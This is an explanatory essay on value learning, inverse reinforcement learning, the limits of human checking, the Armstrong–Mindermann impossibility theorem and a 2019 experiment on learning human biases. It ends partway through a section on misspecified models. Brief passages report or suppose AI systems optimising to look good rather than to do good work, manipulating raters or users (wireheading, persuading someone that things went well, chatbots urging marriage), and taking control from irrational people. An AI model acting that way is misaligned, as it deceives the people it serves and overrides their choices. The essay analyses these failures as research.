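# Value learning from human data and the limits of human checking

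## What value learning is and what it would have to do

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should infer what people value from data about them, such as their choices, feedback or writing, and then act on what it infers. Researchers have worked on versions of the idea since the late 1990s, largely because the obvious alternative, writing the goal by hand, easily goes wrong. When people state a goal, they tend to leave out most of the other things they would not want to lose in achieving it.

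Developers train and test AI systems on what people can check, but some of what people value is hard or impossible to check. A more recent hope for value learning is that an AI that had inferred what people are aiming for might pursue it even where nobody could grade the result. This is much more ambitious than saving programmers some work, and it is also much harder to test.

### The checking bottleneck

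On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a mathematical argument. No human could read it all, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof the day after the announcement. The conjecture had been open since 1859, so checking the proof took far less time than finding it.

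Suppose a woman asks an AI whether she should leave her job and move closer to her parents, and she takes its advice. A year later a researcher asks her to rate her satisfaction with her life from 0 to 10, and she says 8. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) describes life satisfaction as the leading measure of wellbeing among researchers and policymakers. Her answer is about equally consistent with excellent, harmless and bad advice, because she never lives the other life and has nothing to compare the 8 with. An AI that aimed only to raise the number could also do so by persuading her that everything had worked out.

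In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) drew the same distinction between raising someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life. In his other example, someone who wants a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep whichever works. But trial and error can't help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants, because there is no clear result to learn from.

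People's ability to judge what is good or correct limits how they can train and test an AI. This limit is called the checking bottleneck. It affects training because a learning system improves by producing outputs, receiving scores and shifting towards whatever scored well. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls a task verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, can check one in seconds and can check many at once, and when the check tracks real quality closely and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. A Lean proof meets all of these conditions except ranking, while the advice about the job meets none.

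Training can push hard on a check even when the check is weak. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially in areas that are hard to check. This is an impression from using the systems, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect if training rewards whatever gets past the checker.

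Even a machine-checked proof needs some human checking. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with Lean code to certify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the code does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but the checker had certified only the code, and people had to notice the mismatch with the paper. Judging whether the thing we checked is the thing we wanted is a small step in mathematics, but it is most of the work with values.

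### Two kinds of hard-to-check good

A hard-to-check good is something people value but cannot reliably tell whether they have achieved. Some of these goods are hard but not impossible to check. Wei's example is a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment. Testing it on a population would take years, but the trial would eventually give an answer.

Tasks can be hard to check in many different ways, and *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares treating them as one category to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Tasks that are hard to check also sometimes become easier to check as models improve. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes reproducing an experiment in code, a task that would have seemed hopeless to train on in 2023. Every attempt was so bad then that checking it against the task's 14 requirements would have shown little difference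 between attempts. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the same requirements separated the better attempts from the worse ones.

More effort does not always help, however. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much AI safety research consists of "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically. Adding more judges does little good if they all make the same mistakes.

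Some goods can't be checked even in principle. The philosophical essay *The Elements of Well-Being* imagines an amateur sleuth who devotes the last five years of her life to one central project, fails at it, and never finds out. Her days feel to her just as they would have felt if she had succeeded. Someone else might discover the failure, so the failure itself is only hard to check. But no observation of the sleuth or her case could settle whether it made her life go worse. A hedonist, who thinks well-being consists of pleasures minus pains, will say it didn't, while someone who counts achievement as a good in itself will say it did. We also can't check the life that the woman in the earlier example would have led in her old job, in this case because that life never happened. A large enough trial could estimate the average effect of such moves, but not the effect on her.

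The distinction matters because people can build an answer key for a good that is merely hard to check, though doing so may be slow and expensive, but they will never have one for the sleuth's loss, if it was a loss. An answer key is a set of cases whose right answers people already have and can use to score a system.

### The proposal at its strongest

The best-known proponent of value learning is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argued that the field was mistaken in setting out to build machines that optimise a fixed objective. He argued that machines should instead pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, and should learn about them from human behaviour in a very wide sense, including choices, commands, requests, inaction, permissions, artefacts and social structures. In an earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial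 Intelligence*, he pointed to the enormous stock of written and filmed records of people doing things and others reacting. All of this evidence already exists, and producing it didn't require anyone to grade an AI.

Russell also answers the worry that people cannot say what they want. They may "know" their values by acting on them, just as any English speaker can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" though hardly anyone could write down the acoustic rule.

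This suggests a way past the checking bottleneck, although Russell does not put it in those terms. People mostly show what they care about in situations they understand, such as when they feed their children, visit a friend in hospital or apologise. An AI that learned the aims behind this behaviour, and understood consequences better than any person does, could judge a thirty-year pension reform that no voter could evaluate, without anyone having to grade the reform. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) describe a common formal picture of this situation, in which people's true preferences are a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. They distinguish teaching an AI the function from checking that it has learned it, and say that existing theory has mostly neglected the teaching.

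Value learning differs from imitation. An imitator copies what people do, including their mistakes. A system that imitates someone who lost at chess will learn to make the same bad move, whereas a value learner should infer that the player wanted to win and look for a better one. It should also distinguish the person's goals from its own. After watching its owner make coffee, Russell's household robot should learn that the owner wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, argued that training language models to imitate human text invites this confusion, because the models are likely to pick up human goals and pursue them as their own. He cited chatbots that had tried to persuade users to marry them.

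Asking people to rate an AI's outputs is closer to value learning, and the two overlap. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme called reward modelling. People give feedback on an AI's behaviour, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the AI is trained to behave in ways that the second model predicts people will rate highly. The approach assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. This is often true, and it lets people train systems to do things they could not do themselves. The difficulty returns when people cannot evaluate the outcome. Leike and colleagues anticipated this and proposed that earlier AI systems should help people evaluate later ones.

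Debate, another attempt to strengthen the check, has two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who only has to follow the argument. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes only *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts on these problems, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* times *k*. With *d* at 10, each wrong verdict adds on the order of ten mistakes. These are worst cases, but they suggest that strengthening the check also has limits.

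A value learner can also use ratings. On Russell's account, it treats a high rating as evidence, possibly noisy, about what the person wants, rather than as a reward. A system built to maximise ratings stands to gain by manipulating the rater, a failure known as wireheading, whereas for a system that treats ratings as evidence, manipulation would only make the ratings less informative.

### Reward functions, policies and planners

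A reward function assigns each state or action a number that represents how much someone wants it. In Russell's example of a person in a garden, the number might be negative for pricking a finger on a thorn and positive for smelling a rose, unless the person has just smelled it many times. A "value model" is any learned function that scores how good an outcome is.

A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation, often as probabilities. The planner is the process, including its errors, that turns a person's reward function into their policy. Two people who want the same things share a reward function, but they can behave differently because their planners differ, for example when one is tired, in a hurry or bad at arithmetic.

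Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In effect it runs the planner backwards. The catch is that an observer sees only behaviour, so an IRL algorithm has to assume something about the planner before it can start. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most algorithms assume people choose optimally apart from some noise. A standard form of the assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability that a person picks option *a* as

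P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

where V is the value the person places on an option, the sum runs over every option *b* on offer, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better one.

Suppose tea is worth 2 to someone, coffee is worth 1, and β is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the person chooses tea with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. This probability rises to 95% when β is 3 and falls to 50% when β is 0.

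IRL uses the formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. If β is 1, someone who has tea on 73 mornings out of 100 must value tea about one unit more than coffee. If β is 2, the same choices imply a gap of only half a unit.

A worse problem than the unknown β is that noisy rationality allows for slips but always makes the better option more likely, and many human errors don't fit that pattern. Under the formula, a smoker who badly wants to quit but accepts seven of every ten cigarettes that friends offer appears to prefer smoking, and a beginner who walks into the same chess trap every game appears to like the trap. Skalse and Abate give more systematic examples from the behavioural sciences: people weigh the near future more heavily than most IRL models allow, and they are often sensitive to risk where those models assume indifference to it.

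### What "escape" could mean

The claim that value learning escapes the checking bottleneck might only mean that an AI would need fewer human checks. It might learn from a hundred answers what used to take ten thousand, or learn from records that people had already produced for other purposes. That would be worth a lot of money, but the quality of people's judgement would still limit what the AI could learn.

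They might instead mean that the AI would be right where the person supplying the data would be wrong. It would correctly infer that the smoker wants to quit, or that a patient who believes in the bison diet wants to be healthy and is mistaken about the diet. This is a much stronger claim, and in some cases people can test it by running the dietary trial or comparing the chess advice with a strong engine's.

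Or they might mean that the AI would be right about goods no person could confirm, such as whether the sleuth's undiscovered failure was a loss to her. A method could correct many chess blunders and still give people little reason to trust its judgments about such goods.

Value learning faces three objections. The first concerns identifiability, or whether any amount of data could single out one value model. Many different combinations of values and errors produce exactly the same behaviour, and an impossibility theorem shows that preferring the simplest combination does not identify the true one. The second concerns human error. Observation alone cannot establish what counts as a person's aim and what counts as an error, so a designer needs a normative assumption to separate the two. The third concerns validation. Even if an AI had inferred the right values, people would still need a way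 to find that out, and for goods they cannot check, they have no known correct answers to compare with the AI's.

How far a particular method gets against these objections depends on four things, and it pays to ask about each of them separately:

- What data went in? Choices, ratings, written judgements and clicks are evidence of different things.
- What did the designers assume about human error? Every method assumes something, even if only that errors are random.
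- What answer key did they score the result against, and where did its answers come from?
- How far did the result reach? It may have saved people some checking, or corrected them on matters where someone else knew the answer, or got at a good that nobody could have confirmed.

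## Why perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour does not reveal their values

Even an observer who knew everything a person would ever do could not work out the person's values from that knowledge alone. More data often fixes a machine-learning system's errors, but an AI that mistakes a smoker's habit for his wishes could keep making that mistake however long it watched him.

### The easy goal inference problem

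Christiano imagined such an observer in his "easy goal inference problem". An AI has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including sequences she will never come across. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what she wants. The problem is "easy" only because it leaves out the difficulty of gathering data and computing with it. Christiano thought it was still wide open, even for an imaginary person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

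The table lets the AI imitate her perfectly, but to do better than she does, the AI has to identify which entries are mistakes. Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair" in IRL, since it determines which parts of a person's behaviour the AI should keep and which it should discard. Developers can't train an error model in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because two models can predict exactly the same behaviour and still differ on which acts were mistakes.

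For some tasks this hardly matters. When people drive from one town to another, we can reasonably assume that they want to arrive quickly and safely, and that most of their errors are minor. Christiano accepts that IRL works in such narrow domains, but he doubts that it will work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. He is also wary of looking to science for the answer. If researchers did find a principled account of what the human brain is optimising, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which few people want an AI to pursue for them.

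### Splitting behaviour into aims and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They give the observer perfect knowledge of the person's policy, π, and of the environment, so that further watching would add nothing. The observer is looking for a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p that turns R into exactly this policy:

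p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann call any such pair (p, R) "compatible" with the person's behaviour.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To see why, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

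An AI can't make up for this ignorance by acting cautiously. Its regret is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved, both measured by the person's true reward function. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the maximum possible. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow this result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies AI systems that see only a corrupted version of the true reward.

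The proof pairs each reward function R with its reverse, −R. If the best policy under R scores M, the worst scores m, and the AI's policy scores G, then the AI's regret is M − G. Under −R, the best score is −m and the AI scores −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound.

If an AI serves dessert to someone who values either cake at 1 and fruit at −1 or the reverse, serving cake gives it a regret of 0 in one case and 2, the maximum, in the other. Tossing a coin gives it an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar bound, under which an AI facing a rich enough set of possible reward functions loses at least half of the attainable value under one of them. These are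 worst cases, and an actual AI might do much better, but nothing in the person's behaviour guarantees that it will.

A referee for NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, said this part was not very novel. The referee thought the main contribution was the argument that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

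Scientists also have endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. An observer could likewise prefer simpler pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They ask which of the pairs compatible with the person's behaviour have the shortest programs.

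Suppose a person at a buffet takes cake rather than fruit. At least three pairs fit this choice perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What an AI pursuing the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Reward-minimising: takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either, since nothing matters |

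Applied to a whole policy, the greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This is less plausible than it is for a single choice, because it implies that a smoker wanted every cigarette and that a beginner at chess wanted to fall into a trap. An AI that pursued this reward function would help people do exactly what they already do, including making the same mistakes.

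Armstrong and Mindermann call all three pairs "degenerate" and show that they are among the simplest pairs available. Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so the shortest program for such a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few more lines of code can turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore all within a few lines of the shortest program for any compatible pair.

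The true pair also has a negated version that is about as simple. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the extra minus signs add very little code. Suppose a patient wants to be healthy and wrongly believes that a diet of bison and broccoli will help. The negated pair describes someone who wants to be ill but plans so badly that he acts exactly as the patient does. An AI that inferred the negated reward function would try to make the patient ill.

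The last step in the argument is that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. To separate a person's aims from her errors, a pair has to specify how large the error is in every situation, and human errors are intricate. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to contain facts like these, while the degenerate pairs contain almost none. The greedy and indifferent pairs imply that the person never errs, and the reward-minimising pair implies that she always makes the worst choice.

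Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much the same result holds if one counts a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the three pairs in the table, but it would still allow mixtures, such as one in which the person is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

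### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Researchers had known since the first papers on IRL that behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous, but the ambiguities they had studied were milder. Some are harmless, since doubling every reward, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change which option is best. Others disappear when the observer sees the person in more environments. Someone who walks to work through the park may like the park or may just be taking the shortest route, and the observer could tell which if a shorter route opened. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments' dynamics differ in the right way, what the observer learns is guaranteed to carry over to new environments, even if part of the reward function remains unknown. More environments don't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because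 a reversed planner with a reversed reward function behaves like the original pair in every environment.

How much an observer can learn depends heavily on what it assumes about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares two assumptions about a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's regret becomes negligible over time, it can learn her preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the other actions. If it assumes noisy rationality, her mistakes are also informative, because she picks slightly worse options more often than much worse ones. The observer can then bound its error about her whole reward function.

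Skalse and Abate worked out exactly what remains ambiguous about a person's reward function even when she really is noisily rational and the AI knows it. The ambiguity is harmless if the AI stays in the environment where it observed her, because every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks all policies in the same order. This is no longer guaranteed if the environment changes at all.

Suppose, for example, that one of the person's options involves a fair coin, and that the AI's inferred reward function includes a spurious bonus of 100 for heads and a penalty of 100 for tails. These cancel out on average, so they do not change the behaviour it predicts, and no observation of her can expose them. If the AI is then used in an environment where the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the inferred value of the option rises by 20 points (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100) for a reason unrelated to what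 she wants.

The same thing can happen when an AI weighs the future differently from the person. In most IRL models, a reward that is *t* steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 for the person, and the inferred reward function includes a spurious bonus of 90 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. These cancel out for her, because 0.9 × 100 is 90. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.8, the penalty counts for only 80, so visiting the room appears to be worth 10. With larger numbers, the error could outweigh everything she cares about.

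Skalse and Abate prove that such errors can be as large as their measure of distance between reward functions allows, however small the change in the environment or the discount factor. They also show that if the observer's model of the person is slightly wrong about either of these, the inferred reward function can be badly wrong, although a mistake about β, the person's reliability, does little harm. These results too concern what the data can't rule out. An algorithm that favoured simple reward functions would probably not infer a bonus for heads, so a preference for simplicity may well help in these cases, unlike in Armstrong and Mindermann's.

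Discounting causes a deeper problem when people do it inconsistently, as behavioural research suggests they do. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where k is a constant, so its weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits are worth 30 and arrive one step after the exercise. With k at 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile beforehand:

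−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

But once the person has paid and is standing in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is worth 0. A "naive" agent buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it would go home and never buys the membership, and a "resolute" agent buys it and exercises as planned. All three agents have the same reward function.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment, behaviour like this fits several reward functions that imply different best policies for someone who discounts consistently. This holds even if the observer has infinite data and the right model of the person's discounting. The proofs cover tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, and the paper involves no human data. The mathematics also doesn't settle which of a person's conflicting preferences an AI should serve. If a man pays for a gym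 and never goes, someone has to decide whether the AI should serve his plan to exercise or his later choice to go home.

### How much the theorem proves

Theorem 1 and the regret bound are solid, but the argument about simplicity is weaker because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language the true pair could have the shortest program. They therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a reward function or picking its highest value take little code, though what makes a language reasonable is an open question.

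The choice of language matters less in ordinary science, because it changes the length of programs by only a limited amount, which enough data will eventually outweigh. Here the competing pairs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can outweigh it. Whoever picks the language may therefore also be choosing which values are inferred. For example, an engineer used to writing every problem as a cost to minimise might well design a language in which the true pair needs more minus signs than its double.

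Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative. Showing that the true pair is complicated isn't enough, because human behaviour is complicated too. If people really do act by pursuing aims through an error-prone planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might work the same way. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, since they add a few lines to a program that already contains it. One NeurIPS referee found the corresponding step in an earlier draft convincing in outline but said it needed more rigorous support.

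This objection weakens the argument but does not solve the observer's problem. Even if the true pair were the simplest, it would be only a few lines of code shorter than its double. Physicists can ignore a redundant double negative in their laws because it changes no prediction and nobody acts on the difference, but in value learning it would lead an AI to do the opposite of what the person wants.

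Another response is to study how the person thinks. The theorem covers only behaviour, and two people can act the same way for different reasons. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she decides to call. She may want to win his money, and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has an even better hand. Her reward function in the second case is the negative of her reward function in the first.

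If we could read Alice's decision procedure and saw that it consulted only her cards and those on the table, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But that conclusion holds only if the part labelled "cards" represents cards. A human brain has no labels, so we would first have to work out what each part represents. Brain data could still narrow the possibilities a good deal, but we would also need assumptions about which brain processes count as wanting something and which count as making a mistake.

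### Why people can do it

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. Nearly everyone who watches a man throw away his cigarettes on Monday and buy more on Tuesday will say that he is trying to quit. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to artificial ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions", as the paper calls them, concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Examples might be that people seldom want to be ill and that they are more likely to err when they are tired or in a hurry.

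Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of the "is–ought problem", the philosopher David Hume's observation that no set of facts about how things are implies anything about how they ought to be. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes a similar argument about the ratings that developers use to train language models. A rater's recorded choice between two answers is the same whether it comes from a deep ethical commitment, a whim, a wish to conform, a misreading or an attempt to influence what the model does later.

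The comparison with Hume is slightly inexact, since what the smoker wants is presumably a fact about him. But he wants both to smoke and to quit, and calling one desire his aim and the other his weakness is a judgement about which should count. An AI's designers would have to make that judgement themselves, however much they knew about his behaviour.

The same judgement determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI shows people manipulative advertisements, they buy the product, and the AI concludes that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann would say that the AI has overridden people's preferences if it has put them in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. The definition is useful, but it can be applied only after someone has settled what the reward function is. It also implies, uncomfortably, that an AI that served an irrational person's reward function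 as well as possible would have a reason to take control away from them.

Normative assumptions can be simple. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would settle the rest. Some researchers have tried to learn the planner by watching people pursue known goals. But any such assumption needs a source, and the obvious one is people's agreement about what counts as an error.

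This makes it harder to claim that value learning works without human checking. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable pair as one that fits human judgements about rationality. If designers keep only the assumptions whose results look right to people, then people are still checking the AI, but they are checking its account of human mistakes instead of its actions.

That could still be an improvement, since it is much easier to see that a beginner didn't mean to lose her queen than to evaluate a thirty-year pension reform. If assumptions checked on chess players and smokers also held for voters, an AI could use them to correct voters on matters that nobody can grade. But people can't easily check whether the assumptions do hold for voters.

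Agreement about easy cases does not show that people are right. If Armstrong and Mindermann are correct, nobody arrived at the shared assumptions behind it by testing them against behaviour, so the agreement may reflect a shared error. People also disagree in some cases, and they cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices conflict with standard decision theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can affect what people say about their own values. If an AI learned what counts as an error from human judges, its standard would therefore depend partly on where those judges grew up and how researchers asked the questions.

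### Whether there is a single reward function to find

The argument so far has assumed that there is a true pair for the observer to find. Christiano suspected that researchers were more likely to learn from cognitive science that their question wasn't well defined than to get an answer to it. Spizzirri gives a philosophical reason to agree, based on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and loyalty are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. A reward function puts everything on one scale, so for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal.

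A single number for each option can't always capture how a person values them. A woman deciding whether to leave her job and move closer to her parents may find that neither option seems better to her. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year in salary should settle the matter, but it probably won't. Unless she is simply unsure, her values can't be represented by one number for each option.

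One common reply is to give the AI several scores for each option, such as one for career and one for family, and to let it reject only options that are worse on every score. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem, because the AI eventually has to act. It must then weigh the scores against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which isn't practical for a system that makes millions of decisions.

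This seems too pessimistic. If two options really are incommensurable, choosing either is not a mistake, so an arbitrary choice does no harm that a better AI could have avoided. Where the decision matters to the woman, the AI can leave it to her, as a good adviser would. It could still save her from a move that cost her the job and left her no closer to her parents. A value learner can therefore be useful without assuming that everything she values fits on one scale.

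The theorem still applies without a single scale, though. An observer could reverse both of her scores, reverse the planner to match, and predict the same behaviour. Incommensurability also adds a new way to misread her. She may keep the job because she preferred it, or only because she had to choose one or the other, and the observer needs a further normative assumption to tell which.

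## Learning people's errors from tasks whose goals are known

Suppose a woman takes a snack rather than fruit 73% of the time. The natural logarithm of those odds, 73 to 27, is about 1. Under noisy rationality with β at 1, this log-odds equals the difference in value between the two options, so the snack is worth 1 more to her than the fruit. But suppose temptation adds 2 to the snack's pull while she is choosing, without making her any happier to have eaten it. The log-odds of 1 then equals the difference in value plus 2, so the snack is worth 1 less to her than the fruit.

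If a woman often eats snacks, an AI that ignored temptation would fill her kitchen with them, while one that allowed for temptation would buy fruit. Both would predict her choices equally well, so watching her for longer wouldn't show which was right.

A task whose goal the observer already knows would help. Suppose a researcher gives her the same prize whether she presses a button with a snack on it or a button with fruit on it. Neither button is worth more to her, so any imbalance in her choices must come from the snack's pull. If she presses the snack button 88% of the time, the log-odds is about 2, which is the size of the temptation. An AI could then subtract 2 from her log-odds at the buffet. It would still need someone to decide that temptation is an error and not part of what she wants. It would also assume that a snack on a button tempts her exactly as much as a snack on a plate.

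### Wrong models of people

A model of human error is misspecified when the truth is not among the possibilities it allows. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans point out that ordinary training doesn't expose this, because it tests only a system's predictions, not the values it infers. If someone walks to a closed café, a system that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk.

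In their main example, Alice has nine days to write a paper, and the system has to infer how much she values having it done. The tedium of writing it has a utility of −1 for her, and she puts it off until the last day. After six days of observations, a model that assumes she acts optimally apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to the paper not being worth the effort to her. When she finally writes it, the model treats her behavior as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring, but it does better only because someone thought of procrastination in advance.

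The wrong model can even predict more accurately than the right one. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her goal could get all 100 right, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would make it less accurate than the first. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the details of how she works might reveal her goal. They still worry, because language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words had predicted it better than models built on grammatical theory.

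### The 2019 experiment

One response is to let machine learning discover the errors, so that nobody has to list them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people moving around a 14 × 14 grid. Seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. The simulated people had five biases:

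- Naive discounters set out for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way.
- Sophisticated discounters foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it.
- Overconfident planners underestimated the risk of slipping and walked close to penalties.
- Underconfident planners made long detours to avoid penalties they were unlikely to hit.
- Myopic planners never noticed distant rewards.

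Shah and colleagues added an optimal planner and then a noisy version of all six, which made twelve demonstrators.

A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing a policy. If researchers know the rewards, they can adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour. They can then hold the trained network fixed and infer unknown rewards by adjusting them until the network's policy matches the behaviour.

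In one version of the experiment, the network learned the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. Those 7,000 grids served the same purpose as the buttons in the snack example. The other version had no known rewards and assumed that people are close to optimal. Its network first learned to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the biased behaviour.

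To score each method, Shah and colleagues let an optimal planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected. Averaging their results over the demonstrators with and without noise gives:

| How the AI modelled the planner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
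| Network, planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, planner adjusted from an optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning algorithm, assuming near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Overall, learning the planner beat assuming either optimal behaviour or noisy rationality, but much of the gain came from learning how noisy the demonstrators were. When demonstrators had no noise, the planner learned from known rewards did no better than assuming optimal behaviour. It helped most with noisy discounters, scoring about 99%, while assuming noisy rationality scored 77% or less. With noisy overconfident demonstrators, it scored 79%, slightly worse than the 84% from assuming noisy rationality.

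When Shah and colleagues removed the optimal start and supplied no known rewards, the score fell to about zero, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

The paper concluded that the network's imprecision seemed to hurt performance more than learning the biases helped, because with the optimal demonstrator an exact planning algorithm scored 98% and the learned planner 87%. The full results are more mixed. The exact algorithm did very well on biased people who made no random slips, even though it ignored their biases, but it did badly on most of the noisy ones. Real people make random slips, so the comparison with an optimal demonstrator probably makes learning look worse than it was.

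The imprecision was also a limitation of the networks of 2019. Better ones might remove most of it, but researchers would still need known rewards as an answer key. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah called the version with known rewards unrealistic in practice. Filan suggested that researchers could get closer by paying people in lottery tickets, a method from economics. Each ticket adds the same chance of winning, so two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much as one, whereas $20 may not be worth twice as much as $10. This holds only for people who maximise expected value, so a researcher who used tickets as an answer key would have to count any other way of valuing them as an error. The disagreements over the Allais paradox show that not everyone would accept that.

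### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one alarming result and one reassuring one. Both compare a person's actual behaviour with what the AI's model predicts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

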